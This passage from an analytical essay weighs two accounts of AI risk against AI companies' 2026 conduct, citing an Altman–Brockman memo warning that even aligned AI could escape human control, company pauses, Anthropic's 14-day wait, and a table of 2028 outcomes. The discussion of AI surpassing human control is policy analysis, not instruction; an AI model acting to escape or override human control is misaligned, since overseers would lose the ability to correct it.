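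A memo that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published on 30 November comes closest to an exception. They propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and warn that even "perfectly aligned AI" could be beyond human control. Because this warning is about AI that does what its makers want, it is closer to the systemic account than anything in the September proposals. But it concerns systems too intelligent for people to understand, and OpenAI has not yet held anything back because of it.

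Overall, the companies' behaviour in 2026 barely favours either account, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The agent-centric account makes no firm prediction about how companies respond to a warning. The systemic account is compatible with short pauses, but long, expensive ones would be evidence against it.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

Over the next two years, it should become easier to distinguish between the two accounts, because the companies have now made promises with specific dates and durations that outsiders can compare with the companies' actions.

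| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| A leading company stops for longer than its lead, loses first place and still doesn't restart early | Caution can survive competition |
| Rivals adopt a common limit, and independent auditors confirm that it delayed a model at least one of them wanted to release | Caution can survive competition |
| A company withdraws a profitable, reliable product because customers are losing the ability to manage without it | Caution can survive competition, even for slow harms |
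| Companies shorten their waiting periods or widen the exemptions as rivals catch up | Competition overrides caution |
| Auditors report serious faults, and the companies release the models anyway | Competition overrides caution |
| Companies keep pausing for a few weeks after each incident | Neither by much, since both readings allow it |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a convenient early test. It exempts work on alignment and security, and the company decides which work qualifies. An embedded evaluator could record the share of projects exempted each time. If that share rose from a tenth to a half while Google or a Chinese company was catching up, the rule would have weakened even if Anthropic never formally broke it.

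If Congress imposed a binding 90-day wait and companies obeyed, that would show that a state can still restrain an industry that wants to be restrained. The law would be stronger evidence against the systemic account if it survived after the companies changed their minds and started lobbying against it.
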